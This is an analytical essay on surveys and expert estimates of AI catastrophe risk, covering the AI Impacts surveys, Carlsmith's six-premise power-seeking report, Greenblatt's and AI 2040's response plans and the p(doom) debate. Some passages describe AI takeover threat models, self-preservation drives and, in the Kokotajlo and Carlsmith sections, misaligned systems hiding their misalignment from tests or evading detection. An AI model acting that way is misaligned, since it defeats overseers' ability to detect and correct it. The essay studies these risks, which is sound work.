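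People also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would lose power, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence. The choice of definition can change an estimate a great deal. In the online discussion of the results, a safety researcher gave AI takeover within ten years a probability of about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

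The organizers also asked which of 14 fields most needed significantly more resources, and let people choose up to three. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21% would have chosen each one. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

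Attendees were choosing where additional resources would do the most good, which depends on how much a field already has and how much more work would achieve. Their choices therefore don't show that they think the technical problem is easy. In the earlier table of three technical problems, massive research reduced the failure rate by four percentage points for the easy problem and five for the nearly impossible one. Someone who thought alignment was like either of these could reasonably prefer to fund something else. A person who expects alignment to fail has an especially good reason to choose advocacy, since it might persuade governments to stop companies from building the systems. One attendee wanted to list a slowdown or pause as its own category and give it much more support.

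Another attendee said their answers about resources mainly reflected which areas were neglected. In memos written for the Summit, attendees broadly agreed that the safety field lacked talented people more than money, so extra funding might not buy much extra research. They disagreed about how difficult alignment is, though nobody asked them to express their views as probabilities. Some thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned, in a way that would be an existential danger in more capable systems.

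In a related question, attendees rated whether several dangers deserved more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 to +2. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, while people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78. The negative score came almost entirely from attendees who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned toward giving misalignment more resources. Another possible explanation for the low score, suggested by a critic of the survey, is that some attendees assumed a fixed budget and so had to take resources away from something.

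The same critic objected to how the organizers had chosen and prepared the attendees. The critic argued that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent members of that group that promoted work on human takeover. In the critic's view, presenting the answers as what "leaders and key thinkers" believed amplified views the organizers had selected for. The critic guessed that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

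An organizer replied that many people had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, and that some of the memos highlighted at the start had received relatively few votes from attendees. The reply addresses part of the complaint about the memos but not the one about invitations. Another commenter named five groups outside the dominant one, including MIRI, academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. The invitations could have skewed the 25% median in either direction. More people from MIRI would probably have raised the average, because its staff gave very high estimates in 2021, while more academics would probably have lowered it.

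### How hard do machine-learning researchers think alignment is?

AI Impacts surveys a much larger and less specialized group. In 2023, it received responses from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, a figure AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community.

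Some respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then rated how important the problem was, how valuable it was to work on today, and how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, 36% called it harder than other problems and 21% called it much harder. Respondents also rated it as harder in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

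The difficulty question is valuable because it leaves out what happens after a failure. A respondent can answer "much harder" without taking a view on whether companies would deploy an unsafe system or governments would stop them. But the answers only rank alignment against other problems in AI, and don't give the probability of solving it with a given level of research effort. Someone who thinks most problems in AI are easy could call alignment "harder" and still expect researchers to solve it comfortably. The comparison also shifts over time as researchers solve some of the other problems and take up new ones.

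Russell's argument also covers only part of alignment. It concerns a system that follows its instructions literally when its users wanted something else. A system might also understand what people want but pursue a different aim, and respondents who found Russell's problem manageable may have thought this second problem was harder.

The answers show that people can consider the problem hard without expecting a catastrophe. In 2023, 57% of those asked rated it harder or much harder than other AI problems, and 53% of those who received the most general question about extinction gave a probability below 10%. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so both figures estimate shares of the same population. At least 10% of that population must therefore belong to both groups, and the real overlap could be much larger.

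Most respondents also called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. As at the Summit, respondents could give extra work a low priority without thinking the problem was easy. Some may have thought it was too early to make progress, or that more effort would not help.

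### Does naming a cause raise the estimate?

The surveys also included several questions about extinction risk. In 2023, about half of the respondents received a question about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A quarter received a question about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The rest received the first question with a 100-year limit.

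Nearly all respondents also answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed such machines would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example given for the worst outcome.

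| Event | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 38% |

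In both years, the median for "inability to control" was twice the median for AI advances in general. It should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction.

Each person saw only one of the extinction wordings, so no one contradicted themselves. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, and the wording itself probably raised the answers. The 2023 means differed by 3.2 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, based on the sample sizes and spreads in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

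The doubled median makes the effect look larger than it was. Respondents tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely anything in between, so the median jumps when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for "inability to control", so a difference of about four percentage points doubled the median.

Naming a cause could have this effect in at least two ways. It may help people picture how the event would happen, which makes it seem more likely. "Future AI advances" covers every kind of progress, so people may think of medical tools and better search engines before they think of an uncontrollable system. Some respondents may instead give a conditional answer, as a forum reader suspected in Bensinger's survey, and estimate how likely extinction is if humans can't control AI.

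Bensinger's questions named a cause, but the 2020 survey's main risk question did not. If naming a cause changed safety researchers' answers as much as it changed answers in the AI Impacts surveys, it would explain only three to five points of the 17-point difference between the means of Bensinger's survey and the 2020 survey.

For the question about high-level machine intelligence, respondents assumed that extremely capable machines would exist. That assumption should usually make extinction from AI more likely, but in 2023 their mean estimate was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the question without it. The format may explain the difference, because respondents could give extinction a high probability only by giving less to four other outcomes on the same screen, two of them good.

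Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes AI Impacts for its extinction wording because it says the wording promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. The lower mean on the five-outcome question gives the criticism some support, but the median was 5% on both questions, and in 2022 the means were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%. The extinction wording may have encouraged some very high answers without changing the typical one much. AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, so the typical answer does not depend on those who were already worried.

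### What has changed since 2023?

AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The median again makes a modest change look large, since the share of respondents who gave at least 10% across all three extinction wordings rose only from about 47% in 2023 to 51%.

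The sample has also changed slightly. About 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, down from 15%, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organizers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its sample from. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

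In the same edition, 72% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. This may be so much higher than the 15% at the Summit because AI Impacts counts policy research as safety research and didn't make respondents choose among 14 fields. Neither figure measures how hard respondents think alignment is.

Ratings of concern don't isolate difficulty either. In 2024, 46% of respondents thought powerful AI systems with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought the same of AI causing a catastrophe. According to the report on the 2023 edition, people may rate a scenario as concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Difficulty could also influence the rating, but there is no way to tell how much.

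Portfolio also describes another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos or job losses, which seem closer and more certain.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated harms from 24 AI risks over five years in a "business-as-usual" scenario, and gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The threshold for a catastrophe was far lower than in the other surveys, at around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so many such events would leave humanity's long-term future intact. The estimates are conditional on business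 as usual, but they measure harm rather than technical difficulty. An expert could give a high number because they think alignment is hard, or because they expect criminals to use perfectly obedient AI for cyberattacks.

### One added condition at Harvard

In March 2026, the audience at an event at Harvard University answered almost the same question as the AI researchers and gave estimates ten times as high as the researchers' median. The event was a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after it.

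The survey used the general extinction question from AI Impacts, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was about 50%. Among the AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%.

The added condition should raise the estimate of anyone who thinks regulation or public pressure might prevent a catastrophe, but it is unlikely to account for a tenfold difference. Suppose someone gave 5% overall and 50% if nobody intervened. Even if outside intervention always prevented a catastrophe, they would have to put the chance of no intervention at 10%, because 10% of 50% is 5%. If intervention sometimes failed, that chance would have to be even lower. Few people who follow the AI industry would be that confident that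 someone will intervene.

The surveys also differed in their respondents, timing and answer format. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die. Half of the 89 worked outside academia and another 15% had retired, while AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers. AI had become much more capable in the more than two years between the surveys. The audience chose from seven bands, while the researchers could type in any number. The middle band, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have appealed to people who had no idea what to answer.

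Kestin and Soares name the added condition as one likely reason for the gap, along with these other differences, but they don't estimate how many points it added. It may have added several or almost none. They could have estimated this by asking half of the audience the original question.

The comparison of answers before and after the talk is sounder because the same people answered the same question. The median moved up to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose by about six points. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the polling was anonymous.

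Even with the "unimpeded" condition, answers depend on companies' decisions as well as on technical difficulty. The condition rules out only intervention from outside the companies, so respondents still have to guess how much alignment research companies will do, whether they will hold back a system that fails its tests, and what happens if they don't.

### What separates the more worried from the less worried?

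A single probability of catastrophe also doesn't show which beliefs produced it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined some of those beliefs by asking 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. Experts in one tended to see AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other tended to see it as an agent that humans may be unable to control.

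The table shows participants' average agreement with six of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before they read any material on AI safety.

| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
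| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups differed surprisingly little on whether advanced AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. The gap was more than four times as wide on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved system. In the chain from the example of two forecasters, this wider disagreement is mainly about containing a failure, rather than how likely alignment is to fail. An academic who believes people can always turn off such a system can think alignment is very hard and still see little danger.

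Concern about AI can also depend on when people expect AGI. Safety researchers were much more likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI and that it is close enough to worry about. Someone who expects AGI in a century may be unconcerned today without having any view on how hard it will be to align.

These averages are rough, because only about 9% of the sample, or around ten people, were safety researchers. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the project. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

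Field also found that the least worried experts tended to know the least about AI safety concepts. One such concept is scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among participants who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Another is instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of all participants had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

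Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn what the terms mean. Participants then read a short passage, in most cases one warning about advanced technology, and rated the statements again. Their answers barely changed, but a few minutes of reading gives people little familiarity with a field, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

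## How far does the estimate move with the response assumed?

Some researchers have estimated the risk separately for a world where people try hard to avoid an AI catastrophe and one where they barely try. A single researcher's estimate can change tenfold with the response assumed. Surveys seldom ask for separate estimates like these, although the 2020 survey came close when it asked people to imagine that one community did no further work.

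### Ryan Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes five levels of response, each needing less political will than the one before. In Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on a controlled transition to advanced AI. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, and in Plan C the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, only a small team inside the company works on the problem, with little support from anyone else. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

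Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. For Plan D, which is roughly today's world, the estimate was about 45%.

An overall probability of takeover is the average of these conditional estimates, weighted by the chance of each plan, so it has to fall between 7% and 75%. Suppose someone accepted Greenblatt's figures and, for simplicity, ruled out Plans B and C. If they gave Plan A a 20% chance, Plan D 60% and Plan E 20%, their overall estimate would be 0.2 × 7% + 0.6 × 45% + 0.2 × 75%, or about 43%. If an election then persuaded them that Plan A had a 30% chance and Plan E only 10%, their estimate would fall to about 37%, even though they had learned nothing about how hard alignment is.

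The gap between Greenblatt's 7% and 75% combines the effects of three differences, so it doesn't measure technical difficulty either. Compared with Plan E, Plan A involves much more research, more time, and governments that are willing to hold companies back.

### What the authors of *AI 2040* expect

Greenblatt also wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. In this scenario, published in July 2026, the US and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* also calls this response Plan A, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

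Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared Plan A with the alternatives in a supplement. The table gives his estimates, as reported in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), of the chance that misaligned AI takes over if the US attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of probabilities that five of the authors gave to each plan happening. The plan letters correspond only loosely to those in Greenblatt's 2025 post.

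| Plan | Response | Chance of misaligned takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | US sabotages China's AI program to gain time for safety work | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows US companies | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

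The five plans could have probabilities of 10%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 40%, all within the authors' ranges, with 10% left for other possibilities. The average of Lifland's estimates for the five plans, weighted by those probabilities, is a 61% chance of takeover. A more optimistic set of weights (15%, 15%, 25%, 10% and 25%) gives 56%, and a more pessimistic set (3%, 8%, 9%, 20% and 50%) gives 66%.

The average changes by only 10 points between the hopeful and gloomy weights, while the risk differs by 47 points between Plan A and Plan D. No author gives Plan A more than a 15% chance, so even a very effective plan has little effect on the average. A reader who saw only the 61% could easily conclude that Lifland thinks a catastrophe is likely whatever people do.

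Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The authors' individual estimates support that ranking but differ widely on how much better Plan A is. Under Plan A, in which the world makes a large effort, their estimates of takeover risk range from 19% to 30%. They disagree much more about Plan D, in which the world doesn't make that effort, with estimates from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director).

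Kokotajlo therefore expects Plan A to reduce the risk by at least 60 percentage points compared with Plan D. Greenblatt expects a reduction of about 26 points, from 45% to 19%. This resembles the earlier contrast between two people who expect the same failure rate at one level of effort but draw curves with different slopes, though the two may also disagree about deployment and containment.

Greenblatt's 19% is much higher than the 7% in the 2025 post, although the figure for Plan D is the same. The 7% was conditional on a nearly ideal Plan A. If a government can announce a slowdown and then run it badly, "Plan A happens" and "Plan A goes well" are different conditions, and anyone giving an estimate has to state which one they assume.

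Lifland also assigns an amount of safety research to each plan. Plan D includes about 200 researcher-years and Plan A about a million, half of the two million in the example in Note B of Bensinger's 2021 survey. The 47-point difference in risk between the plans doesn't isolate the effect of that research, because Plan A also stretches the transition from AI that automates coding to AI capable of a takeover from about one year to six, makes almost all AI research public and puts governments in charge of the pace. Under Note B, respondents were to add the research and change nothing else, so Lifland's figures can't be used to answer Question 1.

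### Solvable, but not in time

In a late-July interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts Plan A. They report that Plan A's authors gave it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. The chance that the world both adopts such a plan and suffers a catastrophe anyway is therefore between 0.75% and 3%. Almost all of the danger Kokotajlo sees comes from worlds without Plan A.

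The 15% is lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover under Plan A, which start at 19%. The events differ, since a takeover need not be a total catastrophe, and the interview doesn't specify how well governments carry out the plan. Estimates of the chance that Plan A happens have also changed. Hamamoto found a range of 3% to 15% in October, which may be lower partly because it leaves out plans that only resemble Plan A. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

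In the interview, Kokotajlo separates how difficult alignment is from what he expects to happen. He thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well. But his all-things-considered view is that they won't solve it in time, and he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions. The two views are consistent because he doesn't expect people to carry out the plan that well.

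He also says how his view of the problem changes with the amount of effort. He thinks three months would almost certainly be too short, and a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. If people could first build aligned AI systems as good as human researchers, and run a billion of them at a hundred times human speed, he finds it plausible that those systems would solve the problem in a few years. He gives no numerical probabilities for these cases, but his answers are much more informative about the technical problem than the 15% is.

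He says this would take so long partly because some failures may stay hidden. A capable system that realizes it is misaligned could hide this until hiding it no longer matters, so researchers can't rely on quick tests to find every mistake. He also expects that developers will have to stop and redo work several times as they change how they build and train AI.

The 15% is also a poor guide to the failure rate because, under Plan A, governments can extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Researchers could therefore fail for many years without causing a catastrophe, as long as the agreement survived.

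In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, names the collapse of the agreement as the biggest risk of going too slowly. He points out that the nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks a longer delay lowers the risk from AI but raises these other risks, until further delay does more harm than good.

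*AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S. It says the choice between Plan S and Plan A depends on how long an agreement between the US and China would last and how hard alignment is. Two people who agree on how hard alignment is could still choose different plans because they disagree about how long the agreement would last.

### A conditional claim in a book title

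In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. They consider this conditional claim close to certain, but it doesn't imply any particular overall probability of catastrophe, because that also depends on whether anyone builds such a system.

Suppose two readers finish the book and both give a 95% chance that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence this way. The first thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will, so their overall estimate of death by this route is 85.5%. The second expects governments to agree on a ban and puts the chance at 40%, which gives 38%. If a survey asked only for the total, their answers would differ by 47.5 points even though they accept the book's argument equally.

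The claim specifies the methods, so it describes technical difficulty more closely than an overall estimate does. It gives little indication of what a much larger effort might achieve, and Yudkowsky doesn't think every possible method would fail.

The claim also combines failure with its consequences, since everyone dies only if alignment fails and people then cannot stop the system.

### Difficulty as one factor among six

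Carlsmith separates these questions in his 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true, and all the premises concern events by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful task, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

| Premise, shortened | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
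|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
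| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 3 is about difficulty. If the other five premises stay the same, raising its probability from 40% to 80% doubles the total to 10.3%, and lowering it to 10% reduces the total to 1.3%. Even certainty that premise 3 is true gives only 12.8%, because the other premises could still be false. A person could therefore be sure that alignment is much harder than its alternative and still think it far more likely than not that no such catastrophe happens by 2070.

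People who agree about difficulty can still reach different risk estimates because of the other premises. Suppose two readers accept all of Carlsmith's numbers except those for premises 4 and 5, which depend heavily on how society responds. One trusts people to react well and gives these premises 30% and 15%, while the other gives them 90% and 80%. The first reader's total is 0.9% and the second's is 14.2%, about 16 times as high.

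Premise 3 measures more than technical difficulty, however. It compares two kinds of system, and the dangerous kind must look attractive enough for someone to deploy. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but he is less sure how hard it is to build one that behaves well in the conditions it will actually meet. He also expects regulation, legal liability and fear of a public backlash to make developers wary of systems they aren't sure about. All of these lower his estimate, so the 40% already includes part of society's response.

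The premise doesn't state a level of research effort either. Carlsmith mentions that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress, so his 40% averages over the amounts of research he thought might happen before 2070.

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 but didn't publish a new value for each premise. Doubling premise 3 from 40% to 80% would be enough to explain the change. Raising premise 1 from 65% to 90% and premise 5 from 40% to 60% would also be enough, giving 10.7% with premise 3 unchanged. The new total therefore doesn't show whether he had come to think alignment was harder, AI was closer, or society was less likely to recover from a failure.

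Small changes to the probability of every premise compound quickly. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If all six premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 46% to produce the low result and 86% to produce the high one, and neither seems extreme for a single premise. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time, and he advised readers not to put much weight on the number.

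### A chain that ends at 2.6%

In an EA Forum review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a critic used a similar method to argue that a catastrophe was much less likely than they thought. The critic gave a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, and a 30% chance that ordinary training would leave those agents catastrophically misaligned. If it did, the critic gave a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods would also fail, a 40% chance that people would carry on despite near misses, and an 80% chance that the AI would be able to kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying the five gives a 2.6% chance of catastrophe.

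The second and third steps, the technical ones, together imply a 9% chance that alignment fails. According to the critic, Yudkowsky and Soares see almost no chance that ordinary training would be enough. Adopting their view on that step alone raises the total from 2.6% to 8.6%. If the more sophisticated methods were certain to fail too, the total would be 29%.

That is still far from the near certainty in the book, so technical difficulty explains only part of the disagreement. Much of the rest comes from the critic's estimate of a 60% chance that people would shut down a misaligned system after a near miss. Even if the critic were fully persuaded about alignment, the two sides could still be far apart on what people would do next.

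The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. The critic put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from other uses of AI higher, at perhaps 8%.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky has criticized this kind of reasoning as the "multiple stage fallacy" because someone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. The critic of the book noted that five steps with a 90% chance each give a combined chance of only 59%. Ten such steps would give 35%. The arithmetic is correct, but people may choose 90% because they are reluctant to sound more certain. If the evidence justified 99% for each of the five steps, the combined chance would be 95%.

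A related problem arises when the steps have a common cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In the careless world, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and in the careful world each has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give each safeguard, taken alone, a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying those three numbers gives 12.5%. The correct answer is nearly three times as high:

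P(all three fail) = 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

The reply is that the forecaster should have multiplied conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the first safeguard fails, the world is probably careless, and the chance that the second fails rises from 50% to 82%. If both fail, the chance that the third fails is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%, so a chain with properly conditional estimates doesn't understate the risk.

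Carlsmith and the critic both define their steps this way. Carlsmith also says that premise 4 becomes much more likely once he assumes premises 2 and 3, which suggests that he tried to make the adjustment. But to answer premise 5, a reader has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then judge what would happen next. Carlsmith accepts that people may not fully do this, and so may treat the premises as less closely related than they are.

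As a partial check, he condensed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also restated both versions as reasons why things would go well. The agreement between the versions is weak evidence that the number of steps had no effect, because he chose the numbers to be consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A reader who saw only the short version might have chosen quite different values.

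He also argues that the alternatives, estimating the probability of catastrophe directly or in two or three steps, can lead people to overlook how many things have to happen first. A flaw in one method doesn't make another more accurate, and some outcomes do require a long series of events.

Even perfect conditional estimates would miss catastrophes that the premises don't describe. For example, AI systems might seek power without meeting Carlsmith's definition, or a developer might release a dangerous one by accident. He therefore treats his product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two to cover such cases. The correction is small if the premises describe most of the danger, as he believes, but someone who expects many other routes to catastrophe would need to add much more.

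Links between the steps can also make the risk smaller than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of failing and society has a 50% chance of responding badly, which multiply to 25%. If visible failures frighten governments into acting, the chance of a bad response after a failure might be only 30%, and the risk would be 15%. The critic relies on this effect in the step about near misses.

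Carlsmith expects such warnings too, but doubts they will be enough. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehavior people would catch, so the warnings may become rarer before anyone has solved the underlying problem. Some developers may also continue after a clear warning because they rate the risk lower than others do or are willing to take it for profit or power.

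## Should a survey ask for one probability or several?

A survey should ask for several probabilities as well as the respondent's overall probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called p(doom). The overall figure alone leaves out too much, as Forecasters A and B showed, but without it nobody can check whether a respondent's other answers add up to what they believe. Not everyone in the field agrees, and some people want to drop p(doom) altogether.

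### The case against a single number

Yudkowsky objects to asking people for p(doom), their probability of doom, in a thread on X that Raymond Arnold reproduced in August 2025 in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He says he spent two decades telling people at parties to stop exchanging made-up dates for the arrival of AGI, and they then started exchanging p(doom) instead. He argues that people with the same number can have very different models of what will happen, and that most have had no training in calibration, the skill of matching stated probabilities to how often things turn out to be true. He also says the number has become a badge of identity, like an astrological sign. He thinks any probability of doom should be conditional on what humanity does, and he would rather hear what minimum policy people think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

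A user called Orthonormal replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit himself in an essay that expressed humanity's chance of success in log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting to change the log-odds and never gave an absolute figure. The distinction makes sense for someone already committed to the work. Doubling the odds of survival adds the same amount to the log-odds whether the odds start at 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 100, so a researcher can judge a project without knowing the starting point. Someone choosing between AI safety and another cause does need the starting point, because doubling the odds raises the probability of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point in the first case and about one point in the second.

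Arnold thinks that discussing p(doom) has some use but that people fixate on it. He would like most of them to give a range. He would also separate the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. The first figure is closer to a measure of technical difficulty, but "present conditions" also includes today's companies and governments, so the figure still reflects some of what happens after alignment fails.

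Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, considers the overall probability misleading because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. The safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his own estimate because he wasn't confident in it and thought the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

### In defense of a bottom line

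One reader replied to Nielsen that people can forecast outcomes they can influence. Citizens of a country at war ask whether their side is likely to win, even though the answer depends heavily on what their side does next. Such forecasts make sense, but their usefulness depends on who is using them. A family needs the overall chance of defeat to decide whether to flee, but a general deciding where to send troops needs to know how that chance differs under each plan.

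An overall estimate can suggest the opposite of what its author believes. Suppose someone puts the risk at 80% if companies race to build superintelligence, but is 90% sure that governments will stop them and sees no danger if they do. The overall risk is 8%. A minister who hears only the 8% may conclude that governments don't need to stop the race.

A weakness of conditional estimates is that they let people avoid committing to an overall prediction. A person who says catastrophe is 95% likely unless governments intervene has made no prediction about what happens if governments intervene a little. One commenter under Arnold's post thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate, and found it especially odd that Yudkowsky should object, given how strong his opinions are. An overall estimate does commit a person to something, but it is hard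 to score. If people are still alive in 2100, they will know only that the catastrophe didn't happen, which is consistent with a 30% risk. For now, the main way to check someone's estimate is to compare it with the other things they say.

Another commenter objected that developers won't build superintelligence with present techniques, so Arnold's first figure may greatly overstate the danger from the techniques they will use, and that people will quote the figure as if it were a forecast. Suppose a respondent puts the risk at 80% with present techniques and 20% with whatever replaces them, and sees a one-in-four chance that developers will still be using present techniques when they build superintelligence. The respondent's overall estimate is 35%, but people are more likely to quote the 80% because it is more striking. Publishing each conditional figure next to the probability of its condition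 would make this mistake harder to make. The meaning of "present techniques" would still change every year, so answers to two surveys five years apart would be about different techniques.

Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy is also unclear. The commenter 1a3orn asked whose policy it meant, since it could be a UN treaty, a US regulation, or a plan that magically enters the minds of the top staff at every leading laboratory. 1a3orn also worried that asking for a single policy would draw people toward dramatic measures when several weaker ones might be enough together. Other readers didn't know how low the risk had to be before a policy counted as preventing extinction. One suggested a threshold of about the background risk of nuclear war. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying he would take any solution that brought the risk down to 50%, but couldn't find the source.

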